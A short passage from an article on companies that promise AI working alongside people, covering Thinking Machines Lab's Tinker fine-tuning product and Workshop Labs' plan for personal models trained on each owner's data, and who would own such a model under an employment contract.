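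### Companies that promise to help people

Some companies are trying to change the direction by selling AI that works with people. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, raised about $2 billion that year after saying it wanted to build such AI, and not only autonomous systems. Its first product, Tinker, lets developers adapt language models with their own data. An insurer could use it to train a model that helps its clerks or one that replaces them.

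Drago describes a more specific plan at Workshop Labs, which wants to give each person a model that has learned from their own data and acts only in their interest. Because the model would capture knowledge that its owner has never written down, it might do some tasks better than a general model. Drago imagines billions of these models completing tasks and trading information on their owners' behalf.

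A model that completes tasks for its owner is an agent, and it may do work that other people are now paid for. Drago's plan would mainly change who receives the money. A claims clerk who owned a model of her own judgment could rent it to several insurers and earn more than she does now. But if her employment contract gave the insurer everything she produced at work, the insurer could claim the model and would have the substitute for her that it wanted.
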